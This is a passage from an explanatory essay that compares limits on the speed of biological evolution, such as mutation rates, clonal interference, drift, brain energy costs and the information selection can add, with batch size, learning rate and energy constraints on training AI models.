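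The theory fits the broad pattern. De Manuel's team reports that mutation rates per letter of DNA per generation are two to three orders of magnitude lower in single-celled organisms with huge populations than in vertebrates. The theory explains less of the variation among animals. Nearly all of their rates lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸, although their generation times vary by a factor of about a thousand. One possible reason is that two effects may roughly cancel in long-lived animals. Their populations are smaller and so have more drift, but a repair fault that causes damage every year does more harm before they reproduce.

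*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* raises a more serious objection. It calculates where the drift barrier should lie for a range of species. The actual mutation rate was well above the barrier in every species, and more than 3,000 times the barrier in baker's yeast. If these calculations are right, selection stops lowering the rate long before drift would prevent it. Accurate copying and repair also have disadvantages, which may keep the rate up.

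On either account, mutations are rare largely because selection has lowered the mutation rate, so their rarity is a weaker explanation for evolution's slowness than it first appears. A species with ten times as many mutations would find beneficial ones sooner, but in an animal like the fruit fly, the additional harmful mutations could cut average fitness to about 15% of the maximum.

### Why more individuals help less and less

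A larger population produces more variants without adding to this load. But if the population in the earlier example grows from 10,000 to a million, with U and s unchanged, the formula 2NUs predicts a successful mutation every 17 generations. Each takes about 920 generations to spread, so about 55 would have to be spreading at the same time.

An asexual species cannot use recombination to combine beneficial mutations from different lineages. The mutations compete instead, and one that loses has to arise again in a carrier of the winning mutation. Biologists call this competition clonal interference. Lenski's bacteria evolve under it, according to *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution*.

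Neher, Shraiman and Fisher (2011), in *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations*, quote an approximate formula for how fast fitness rises in a large asexual population:

v ≈ 2s² ln(N√(Us)) / ln²(s/U)

The table shows the number of fixations per generation, v/s, for s = 0.01 and U = 10⁻⁵. Because reproduction is continuous in this model, the chance of fixation is s instead of 2s, so the rate without interference is NUs.

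| Population size | New beneficial mutations per generation | Fixations per 1,000 generations without interference | Fixations per 1,000 generations with interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 100 | 2.4 |
| 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 3.4 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4.3 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100,000 | 5.3 |

A thousandfold increase in population only slightly more than doubles the rate. The population wastes nearly all of its beneficial mutations.

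The geneticists Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller argued that sexual reproduction solves this problem. *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (2009) reviews early calculations in which the speed of evolution levels off in large asexual populations but rises in proportion to population size in sexual ones.

Neher and colleagues found that interference also occurs in sexual populations. A new mutation arises in a single genome. If that genome is mediocre, its descendants soon fall behind, because other spreading mutations are raising the population's average fitness. The new mutation survives only if it starts in an unusually fit genome or recombines into one in time. The more mutations are spreading, the faster the average rises and the harder it is for a new mutation to survive.

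How much this matters depends on r, the rate at which individuals exchange genes with others. If r is well above 2s√(NU), interference is minor and adaptation is proportional to NU. With s = 0.01 and NU = 100, r would have to be above 0.2, which means mating more than about once every five generations. At much larger values of NU, the rate of adaptation grows only as log(NU), so raising NU from 10,000 to 100,000 speeds up adaptation by about 25%. The share of beneficial mutations that reach fixation is on the order of log(NU)/NU, or roughly one in a thousand when NU is 10,000. More frequent recombination helps much more than a larger population, because the rate of adaptation increases roughly as the square of r.

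These results come from a model in which mating shuffles all genes freely and each mutation has the same effect regardless of the others. But genes that are close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, took this into account and found that interference limits adaptation to about one fixation per centimorgan every 200 generations. A centimorgan is a stretch of chromosome that recombination splits in about 1% of offspring. The human genome is about 3,500 centimorgans long, so the limit would be around 17 fixations per generation, which human evolution probably never came near. Interference is therefore a good explanation for why huge populations of microbes do not adapt thousands of times faster than smaller ones, but not for the slow evolution of large animals.

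### What small populations lose to drift

Large animals have the opposite problem. Their small populations get fewer mutations, and drift makes selection less effective at favoring good mutations over bad ones. In a haploid population, the standard formula for the chance that a single new variant reaches fixation is (1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns)). This approaches 2s in a large population but can be quite different from 2s in a small one.

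| Population size | Beneficial variant (s = 0.001) | Variant with no effect | Harmful variant (s = −0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.10% | 1.00% | 0.90% |
| 10,000 | 0.20% | 0.01% | Practically zero |

In the population of 10,000, a variant with a 0.1% advantage is 20 times as likely to spread as one with no effect. In the population of 100, it is hardly more likely to spread than a slightly harmful one. If slightly harmful mutations are ten times as common as slightly beneficial ones, the small population will fix about eight harmful ones for each beneficial one, and its fitness will fall.

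Also, in an asexual population, chance eventually removes the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations, and the population cannot recreate them without recombination or a lucky reverse mutation. This process is called Muller's ratchet.

The effect of population size on adaptation is less clear than the theory suggests. *Adaptive Protein Evolution in Animals and the Effective Population Size Hypothesis* cites two simulation studies in which effective population size was only weakly related to the rate of adaptation. *Is adaptation limited by mutation?* suggests that most populations may already contain enough variation for the changes they face. In that case, the pace of adaptation would depend on how often the environment changes, and more mutations or individuals would make little difference.

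### Learning rate and mutation rate

Gradient descent calculates a useful change for every parameter at every step, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they will help. The 1,700-generation wait is therefore the clearest case so far of a limit on evolution that machine learning lacks.

The size of each change still matters in machine learning. The learning rate determines how far a gradient step moves the parameters, and in this respect it resembles the mutation rate. In the two-parameter network from the first section, each step multiplies the gap between the output and the right answer by 1 − 10η, where η is the learning rate. At 0.05 the gap halves with each step, and at 0.1 a single step closes it. At 0.2 an output that was 5 too low becomes 5 too high, and keeps alternating between the two. At 0.25 the gap grows by half with each step. Too high a learning rate therefore undoes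 earlier progress, as too high a mutation rate does.

Engineers can choose the learning rate and change it during a run, while a species' mutation rate changes only as the species evolves. The best learning rate depends on the batch size, the amount of data used in each step. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested a range of learning rates with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens and found that the best rate grew as the batch size to the power 0.56. Larger batches allow larger steps because they give more accurate estimates of the slope.

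### Batch size and population size

A batch resembles a population in that a computer can process all its members at once, but the examples in a batch do not compete. The algorithm averages their slopes into one update, so it can use information from all of them, while an asexual population loses most of its beneficial mutations.

Larger batches have diminishing returns for another reason. Each example gives a noisy estimate of the slopes for the data as a whole, and averaging over B examples reduces the typical error in proportion to 1/√B. Once the error is small compared with the slopes themselves, more examples barely change the direction of the step. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues described the effect with a simple formula for K, the number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance:

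K = K_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

K_min is the number of steps needed with an unlimited batch size, and B_crit is the critical batch size. The total amount of data is the number of steps times the batch size, and it approaches its minimum, D_min, when batches are very small.

| Batch size | Steps | Data |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth of critical | 9 × K_min | 1.1 × D_min |
| Critical | 2 × K_min | 2 × D_min |
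| Eight times critical | 1.1 × K_min | 9 × D_min |

Doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps and hardly changes the total amount of data, as long as the batch is well below the critical size. Well above that size, doubling saves almost no steps and nearly doubles the data. The formula has a minimum number of steps, K_min, that no amount of parallel hardware can reduce.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly on OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained copies of a partly trained model for another 2 billion tokens, each with a different batch size, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the result. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens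 each, or about 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar in the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models. When they trained the smaller model again and doubled the batch size twice along the way, it needed 43% fewer steps and ended up slightly better than the original.

Estimates of the critical batch size depend on the method and the task. Merrill and colleagues found that an older shortcut, which infers the size from how much gradients vary between examples, gave values several orders of magnitude too low. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) reports a critical batch size of only about 570 for models trained on records of user behaviour.

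Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using eight attempts per problem. With 64 to 1,024 problems in each batch, the model learned about the same amount per attempt, so doubling the batch size nearly halved the number of training steps needed. This no longer held with 2,048 and 4,096 problems. Within the useful range, larger batches reduced the time needed to reach a target score by up to 29% on the same hardware, mainly because the chips generated attempts more efficiently when producing many at once.

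In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) objects that the 2018 formula implies that a batch size of one uses data most efficiently, but in practice the best batch size grows with the amount of data. He fitted a formula with separate terms for batch size and number of steps to results from several hundred training runs. In this formula too, larger batches cannot fully replace steps, because the term for steps remains no matter how large the batch is.

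The pace of AI depends on how the critical batch size changes as training runs grow. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) relies on an earlier finding that it grows in proportion to the amount of training data raised to the power 0.47. Ten times as much data then allows a batch about three times as large, and the run needs 3.4 times as many steps. Schaipp's best batch size grows slightly faster, which gives 2.7 times as many steps. If the critical batch size instead levels off permanently, as it did within the OLMo runs, ten times the data needs ten times the steps. In all three cases, a larger run takes longer unless each step becomes faster, even if the developer has unlimited chips.

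### Parallel training runs

Developers can also use spare chips for many separate training runs, with different settings or random starting points, and keep the best model. This is closer to selection in a population than a large batch is, and it has similar diminishing returns. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. Neher and colleagues use the same kind of approximation for organisms, with the fittest of N individuals about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average.

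Researchers can combine improvements from separate training runs, much as recombination combines genes from different parents. If one run reveals a better learning rate and another a better mixture of data, the next run can use both. The combined improvement may not equal the sum of the two, though, because settings interact. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch size and left the learning rate unchanged, the model needed 67% more attempts to reach the same score, and training took longer.

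## Energy costs in brains and in computers

An animal gets a limited amount of energy from its food, and whatever its brain uses is not available for growth, movement or raising young. A variant that enlarges the brain will therefore usually spread only if it brings enough extra offspring to make up for the energy it uses. This applies to every enlargement along the way, because benefits that later mutations might add do not help the current one spread. Gradient steps do not have to make up for their energy use in this way, which is the best reason for saying that AI has escaped evolution's energy limit. But AI systems use far more energy than brains do, and in 2026 the supply of power is one of the limits on how fast companies can build data centres.

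### What a brain costs

The adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and needs about 400 kcal a day, or 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* (Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, 2012) puts the brain's share of the body's resting energy use at about 20% in humans and 9% in other primates. *The atlas of StW 573 and the late emergence* gives 27% for humans and 9.7% for chimpanzees, and estimates 6% to 7.5% for an *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans. On either set of figures, the human brain's share is two to three times that of other primates' brains.

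The difference comes mainly from the number of neurons. According to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel put it at 6 kcal a day per billion neurons in both rodents and primates. At that rate, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would need 516 kcal a day, somewhat more than the 400 above, so the per-neuron figure is approximate.

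It is still accurate enough to estimate the effect of a small increase in brain size. By the same researchers' formulas, a person who weighs 65 kg needs about 2,100 kcal a day at rest, including the energy the brain uses. A mutation that adds a billion neurons raises this by 6 kcal, or 0.3%. If reproduction falls in proportion to the energy diverted, the mutation has a selection coefficient of −0.003 before any benefit from the neurons is counted. Selection favours the mutation only if the added neurons raise reproduction by more than 0.3%.

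### Where the energy came from

Humans and chimpanzees use similar amounts of energy at rest per kilogram of body weight, although the human brain is three times larger. Something else in the human body must therefore use less. In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that it was the gut, which could shrink once human ancestors ate food that was easier to digest. Biologists call this the expensive-tissue hypothesis.

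Some of the best support for the expensive tissue hypothesis comes from fish. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues, 2014) compared cichlid species from Lake Tanganyika and found that those with larger brains had smaller guts and invested more in their young. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues, 2015) studied guppies that breeders had selected for large or small brains. The large-brained guppies had markedly smaller guts, but they weren't more eager to feed and didn't digest their food more efficiently. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between species, because the breeders selected only for brain size and the guts changed too.

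The pattern is much less consistent in mammals. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel cite a study in which mammals with relatively large brains did not have relatively small guts or other costly organs. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* mentions a trade-off between brains and testes in bats that does not hold for mammals generally. Its own results, from two groups of rodents, show smaller brains in mountain populations than in lowland ones. These results fit the broader idea that scarce energy limits brain size, but they are not specific evidence of a trade-off with the gut.

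A species can also pay for a larger brain by taking in more energy, as *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* points out. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated how far this could go on a diet of raw food. They used the feeding times of 11 primate species to estimate how much energy an animal gets per hour, and set daily intake equal to the daily needs of the body and the brain:

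H × 25.4 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6N

Here H is the number of hours spent feeding, M is body mass in kilograms and N is the number of neurons in billions. An ape ten times heavier gets about 3.4 times as much energy from an hour of feeding, but its body needs 5.6 times as much. Beyond a certain weight, a larger body therefore leaves less energy for neurons.

| Hours of feeding per day | Largest affordable number of neurons | Body mass at that number |
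|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 billion | 8 kg |
| 8 | 53 billion | 24 kg |
| 10 | 113 billion | 64 kg |

Gorillas have about 33 billion neurons and already feed for almost eight hours a day. A gorilla would have to feed for another two hours and 12 minutes a day to support a brain that made up 2% of its body mass, as in humans. *Homo erectus*, with perhaps 62 billion neurons, would have needed more than eight hours a day on raw food, and modern humans would need more than nine. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel concluded that *Homo erectus* probably overcame this limit by cooking, which lets people get more energy from the same food in less time.

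The model predicts the feeding times of living apes fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because the researchers used feeding times to estimate intake per hour. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* objects that the model assumes early humans foraged like modern primates that live mostly on plants and fruit. An ancestor that ate more meat and fat could have got more energy per hour without fire. National Geographic raised a similar doubt about gorillas, whose leafy diet takes a long time to eat and might by itself explain why their brains are not larger.

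Both sides of this dispute accept that a better diet can support more neurons. The energy available from a lineage's diet therefore limited its brain size, and the limit moved when the diet changed. This contributed to evolution's slowness partly because larger brains could not evolve until richer food was available.

### Birth and childhood

A fetus depends on its mother for all its energy, and a young infant for nearly all, so her supply limits how large its brain can grow. This idea, the maternal energy hypothesis, has good support in apes and humans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, though neither it nor the expensive-tissue hypothesis works for all mammals. The baby's head also has to fit through the mother's pelvis, so much of the brain's growth has to happen after birth.

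The brain's share of the body's energy peaks several years after birth. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014), by the anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa and his colleagues, uses existing brain scans to calculate the brain's glucose use from birth to adulthood. At its childhood peak, the brain used energy at a rate equal to 66% of the body's resting metabolism, or 43% of the body's total daily energy needs. Researchers had previously thought that the share was highest at birth. Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014) puts the peak at about the age of four, when the body grows most slowly, at a pace more typical of a reptile than a mammal.

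Kuzawa's explanation is that children cannot grow quickly while their brains use so much energy. The matching ages do not prove this, since slow growth could also have evolved because it gives children more time to learn. If he is right, though, the brain's energy use is one reason human generations are long, and counting energy and generation time as two separate limits would exaggerate the advantage of computers.

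### The energy cost of a gene

Energy may also have limited evolution long before there were brains. A cell uses energy to copy a gene's DNA, transcribe it into RNA and make the protein it encodes. Biologists measure this use in molecules of ATP, which carry energy within cells. According to lecture notes from Arizona State University (2022), building one *E. coli* cell takes about 27 billion ATP. A gene that used 27 million would account for 0.1% of that total, so unless it did something useful, its carriers would have a selection coefficient of about −0.001.

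In 2010 the biochemists Nick Lane and William Martin argued that a lack of energy had kept bacteria from acquiring large numbers of new genes. The cells of eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi, contain mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell. In their view, mitochondria provided so much more power per gene that eukaryotes could support far larger genomes.

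Lynch and Marinov disagreed in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene* (2015). They calculated the share of a cell's lifetime ATP that each gene uses. This share generally falls as cells get larger, in bacteria as well as eukaryotes, and they found no sign that mitochondria were necessary. If the gene in the example moved to a cell with 100 times the energy budget and made the same amount of protein, its share would fall to 0.001%. In a species with an effective population size of 10,000, drift would overwhelm so small a disadvantage, and useless genes could accumulate.

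The two sides partly measure different things. *Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic barrier to genome complexity* explains that Lane and Martin count the energy available per gene, while Lynch and Marinov count the energy each gene requires.

Estimates of the energy requirement itself also differ. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* disputes Lynch and Marinov's figure of 23.5 ATP for each amino acid in a protein. By its calculation, that figure would mean *E. coli* needs almost four times as much energy per division as it actually uses. *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, a 2026 reply to Lynch, puts the energy needed to make an amino acid from glucose at 0.28 ATP, about 1/84 of Lynch and Marinov's figure.

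Much of that gap probably comes from what each side counts as a cost. *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits* includes opportunity costs, the energy a cell gives up by building material into a protein instead of burning it. When food limits growth, the energy a cell gives up affects its reproduction as much as the energy it spends, so a larger figure can make sense for calculating selection even if it is wrong as a count of ATP spent.

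The data are also disputed. *Elusive data underlying debate at the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* checked 80 of the 246 published values in a later paper by Lynch and Marinov, and reports that more than half differed from the cited sources or did not appear in them. Its writers were defending their own earlier work, and said they were not challenging the trend that Lynch and Marinov inferred.

Lane and Martin argue that complex life could not evolve until one cell began living inside another. If they are right, energy limits explain a good part of evolution's four billion years. Lynch and Marinov argue that the energy genes require did little to slow the growth of complexity. The evidence that brains use a lot of energy holds whichever view is right.

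### A training run and an upbringing

At a constant 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,500 kWh in its first 20 years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, took 310 million kWh. That would run 88,000 brains for 20 years.

Epoch AI started from an estimate of 246 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chips, which draw up to 700 watts each. It multiplied their maximum energy use by 2.03 to include other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, then took three quarters of the result because chips rarely draw full power throughout a run. The number of chip-hours is the least certain part because Epoch AI had to infer it from vague public statements by xAI.

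The figure for Grok 4 covers only the final version. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) writes that AI companies use many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs. He also says that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, so newer models may well have taken more energy than Grok 4.

The figure for the brain also omits the energy used by the rest of the body and by the evolution that shaped the brain. A brain cannot grow without a body, and 20 years of food at 2,000 kcal a day contains about 17,000 kWh. Counting that energy reduces the ratio from 88,000 to 18,000. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised both points in February 2026, when he said that it takes 20 years of life and food to "train a human", as well as the evolution of the 100 billion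 people who have ever lived.

If each of those people's brains had run at 20 watts for 20 years, together they would have used over a million times as much energy as training Grok 4 did. But some of that energy should also be counted in the computer's total, since people designed the chips and wrote the training text.

A more important difference is that a brain serves one person, while a developer can copy a trained model to any number of machines. If copies of Grok 4 did the work of 88,000 people, the training energy per worker would equal what one brain uses in 20 years. If they did the work of a million people, the figure would be 310 kWh per worker, which a brain uses in less than two years. But a brain can work for several decades, whereas developers often replace a model within a year.

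### Power per running copy

Each copy also uses energy while it works. Suppose a copy occupies eight H100 chips. With Epoch AI's allowances for other hardware and cooling, the chips would draw about 10 kilowatts on average, the same as 500 brains. But a copy can handle many conversations at once. If it handled 100, each would account for about 100 watts, the same as five brains.

Energy per task is often more informative than power, because a model may finish in seconds what takes a person much longer. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy for developing the model. A brain uses that much in under two minutes, so a person who took ten minutes to write an equally good answer would use more than five times as much brain energy as the chatbot.

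AI agents, which carry out longer tasks by themselves, use far more energy than a chatbot uses to answer one message. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, cites a heavy user of the coding agent Claude Code who estimated his daily use as equivalent to about 4,400 typical queries. At 0.34 watt-hours per query, Altman's 2025 figure for ChatGPT, he would use 1.5 kWh a day. His brain uses about a third of that, while his whole body uses about 2.3 kWh at 2,000 kcal a day. So AI does not necessarily use more energy than a person for the same work, even though companies use enormous amounts to train models and run many copies of them.

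### Whether AI escapes the energy limit

AI development is not subject to the requirement that made larger brains so hard to evolve. A company can pay for a training run with investors' money, wait years for a return, and use what it learns from a failed model in the next one. Investors eventually want a profit, but they do not require one from every gradient step. Electricity is also a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. At 8 to 20 cents per kWh, the run's 310 GWh of electricity would cost between $25 million and $62 million.

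Chips have also become more efficient much faster than neurons have. Energy use per neuron is about the same in rodents and primates, which have evolved separately for tens of millions of years. According to Epoch AI, the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year, so the energy needed per operation halves about every two years. Developers have more than offset these savings with larger training runs.

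As a result, AI has not escaped the need for energy in any broader sense. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives estimates for November 2026:

| Data centre | Power capacity for computing | Number of 20-watt brains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 52 million |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 47 million |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 41 million |

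These figures exclude cooling, and a data centre does not always run at full capacity. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It expects the largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, to reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks 93 large AI sites whose combined capacity reached 17 GW in September 2026, ten times the figure two years earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The IEA's worldwide total for all types of data centre is 120 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). The brains of eight billion people use about 160 GW.

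Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports an insurance broker's estimate that data centres' demand for power is growing by 19% a year while the grid grows by 2%. These percentages apply to very different totals, so they are less alarming than they look. If data centres used 5% of a grid's power, a 19% rise in their demand would require only about 1% more power from the grid as a whole. The difficulty is more about where and when the power is available. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but cannot easily get it to them.

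The IEA's findings support this. The agency says that planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceed the peak demand that the local grids can support, and that companies will not build all of them. Renewable power plants take one to five years to complete, while transmission lines can take three to five times as long. Some developers avoid the wait by generating power on site. Ostrovsky notes that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days, but turbines are also in short supply. The IEA also reports shortages of memory chips and of the equipment for packaging advanced chips, so power is not the only bottleneck.

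Ostrovsky thinks that the United States will probably meet the demand, because companies that can afford the chips can usually afford the electricity. But he expects a single site to become too small. If current trends continue, training a leading model could require 10 GW by the end of the decade, while the largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW. Developers could then split the training between several data centres linked by fibre-optic cable.

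A power shortage would slow AI development but not necessarily stop it. A developer with half the power could complete the same training run in about twice the time, whereas an ape could not survive on half its food by living more slowly. Epoch AI puts the limit for a worthwhile run at about nine months, so a developer could stretch a 100-day run to that length and need only a little over a third of the power.

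## How much information selection can add per generation

Evolution would be slow, even with plenty of energy, frequent mutations and short generations, if each round of selection added little information to a population's genes. From the 1960s onwards, several theorists argued that the maximum was around one bit per generation for a whole species. A proof published in 2022 replaced this limit with a much looser one that grows with population size. But evolution approaches the looser limit only when selection is weak and acts on many sites in the genome at once.

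### How selection stores information

DNA has four letters, so it takes two bits to specify one of them. In the simplest case described in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022), selection reliably puts particular letters at n positions in a genome, which stores 2n bits. The other positions hold whatever letters mutation and drift left. If the species evolved again under identical conditions, the same letters would appear at the n positions, but most of the other letters would be different.

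Selection often makes a letter more likely without making it certain, and then it stores less. To measure how much, Hledík and colleagues compare the probability of each outcome with selection, ψ, to its probability under mutation and drift alone, φ, and add up over all the outcomes:

information = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ)

Suppose a position has two variants that would be equally common without selection. The formula gives one bit if selection makes the better variant certain, 0.53 bits if selection makes it 90% likely, and only 0.03 bits at 60%.

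The outcomes can be the possible mixes of genotypes in a population, the possible genomes of one randomly chosen member, or the possible values of a trait such as body weight. The information in a trait cannot exceed the information in the genome, because selection controls the trait only through the genes that affect it. The information in the genome cannot exceed the information in the population's mix of genotypes. A limit on the information in that mix therefore also applies to the genome and the trait.

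### Kimura's limit

The geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early attempt to measure this information in 1961. His reasoning can be followed with the 1,000 beetles from earlier, of which 1% carry a helpful variant. In each generation, the carriers' share grows by the ratio of their fitness to the population's average fitness. For the share to rise from 1% to 100%, these ratios have to multiply to 100, so their logarithms have to add up to log₂ 100:

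sum over generations of log₂(carriers' fitness / average fitness) = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6

The left side is what Kimura called the substitution load, the growth that the population misses because some members do not have the variant yet. If every beetle had carried it from the start, and nothing else had limited their numbers, the population would have ended up 100 times larger. The right side is Kimura's measure of the information gained, so the population misses one doubling for each bit it gains.

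This limits how fast selection can add information. If carriers can leave at most twice as many offspring as the average beetle, the load is at most one doubling per generation, and the population gains at most one bit per generation.

A variant that starts rarer takes more bits to fix. One that 10% of the population carries needs 3.3 bits, while a new mutation in one of 20,000 genomes needs 14.3. Fruit of Preterition's blog post *Selection As Noisy Channel* calls this quantity the variant's surprisal. J. B. S. Haldane had earlier calculated a maximum speed of adaptation from the deaths that selection requires, and *Substitution load revisited* (2025) says the starting frequency is the main factor in his result too.

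*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that Kimura's method can credit a single fixation with more than one bit, which it considers impossible in modern information theory. Choosing between the beetles' two variants would take one bit if both were equally likely to become fixed, but they were not. Drift alone would have fixed a variant at 1% frequency only once in 100 tries, so its success is about as surprising as correctly guessing six or seven coin tosses in a row. Both ways of counting are consistent, but they start from different assumptions, so limits in bits per generation are comparable only if they use the same definition of information.

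### Worden's limit

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit he first derived in 1995. If each pair of parents has n offspring on average, selection can add at most about log₂(n/2) bits of information per generation over the long run. In a stable population, only two of the n offspring replace their parents, and log₂(n/2) is the number of times n must be halved to reach two. The limit is one bit for four offspring, three bits for sixteen, and about ten bits for a fish that lays 2,000 eggs.

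Worden measures information in observable traits instead of in DNA, and calls this measure genetic information in the phenotype. If half of one species has blue eyes and half has brown, while every member of another species has blue eyes, the second species has one more bit of information about eye color. Similarly, if the second species' weights vary half as widely as the first's, it has one more bit about weight. The measure has no simple relationship to genome size, since a long stretch of DNA may affect no trait.

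The limit applies to all the traits under selection combined. If a species can gain at most one bit per generation, that bit has to cover improvements to its immune system, muscles and brain, so the brain gets only part of it. Worden expects the actual rate to be lower still, because selection also has to remove harmful mutations and useful ones take time to appear.

He illustrates this with a new sense organ, such as a detector of electric fields in a fish, that takes 40 bits to specify and raises the number of offspring by 20%. A fish has about a one in a trillion chance of getting all 40 bits right by luck, so he splits the organ into ten stages of four bits, each raising the number of offspring by 2%. One fish in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and this variant takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten stages in sequence take 1,300 generations, an average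 of 0.03 bits per generation.

A species can exceed the limit for a while by recovering something it has lost. If a mole's genes still contained the instructions for an eye but a single gene had switched them off, its descendants could get eyes back within a few generations. Worden's limit applies to the long-run average, and he assumes that such recoveries contribute little to it.

### MacKay's model of recombination

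In 1999 the physicist David MacKay calculated a far higher rate for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good positions. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies.

If the genomes start out random, the average individual has G/2 good positions, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Children who get a random half of their genes from each parent are on average as fit as their parents and vary about as much. The fitter half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so removing the other half adds about 0.4√G good positions to the average. With 10,000 positions, that is 40 in one generation.

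MacKay found that an asexual population gains at most about one bit per generation, while a sexual one can gain on the order of √G bits. Once more than half of an asexual individual's positions are good, a random mutation is more likely to spoil a good position than to repair a bad one, so mutation lowers the children's average fitness. Selection has to make up for this loss before it can raise fitness further.

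Construction Physics' *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition* repeated the comparison in 2026 with 100 simulated creatures that had 200 genes each. In the asexual version, every creature had two children and each gene had a 0.2% chance of mutating. After 200 generations, the average creature had about 187 good genes. The sexual version had no mutation. Random pairs had four children each, and each child inherited every gene from one parent or the other at random. After 33 generations, all the creatures had 200 good genes.

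In the sexual version, each gene would have had about an even chance of ending up good under drift alone. Selection therefore stored about 200 bits in 33 generations, or about six bits per generation. Worden's formula gives a limit of only one bit per generation when each pair has four children.

### Worden's reply

The first of Worden's two main objections to MacKay's result is that MacKay never properly defines the information that the species gains. MacKay counts good positions, and only an observer who already knows which positions are good could do that. The objection is fair for the early generations, when each position is only slightly more likely to be good than bad, but it is not a reason to dismiss the simulation's final state, in which selection has settled all 200 genes.

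The second objection is to MacKay's assumption that fitness is a simple sum. In his model, a creature could exchange any good position for any other without changing its fitness, but swapping letters within a real gene can ruin the protein it encodes. Worden adds that fitness is at least multiplicative. For example, cells get energy from a cycle of chemical reactions, and the whole cycle stops if one enzyme fails.

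MacKay's argument mostly holds when the effects of genes multiply instead of adding. If each good gene raises fitness by 1%, the creature with the most good genes still has the highest fitness, and selection that keeps the top half keeps the same individuals as it would if the effects added. The main difficulty is genes that are useless without each other, like the beetle gene B that helped only beetles with gene A, because recombination can then break up a working combination as easily as create one.

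How realistic the model is therefore depends on the trait. Hledík and colleagues note that surveys of whole genomes commonly find traits that depend on very many genetic variants with small effects. A sum approximates those traits reasonably well, but it is a poor approximation for the first version of an eye. MacKay's populations also start with half of their positions good, so they never have to wait for a useful mutation.

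Worden's example of the electric sense relies on an equally convenient assumption, that the ten stages happen in sequence. He then argues that sex could not speed up the spread of any one of them. In the simulation, sex made a difference because it let many variants spread at the same time. If the ten stages did not depend on each other, a sexual species could complete all of them in little more than the time needed for one. Worden admits that his argument is not rigorous.

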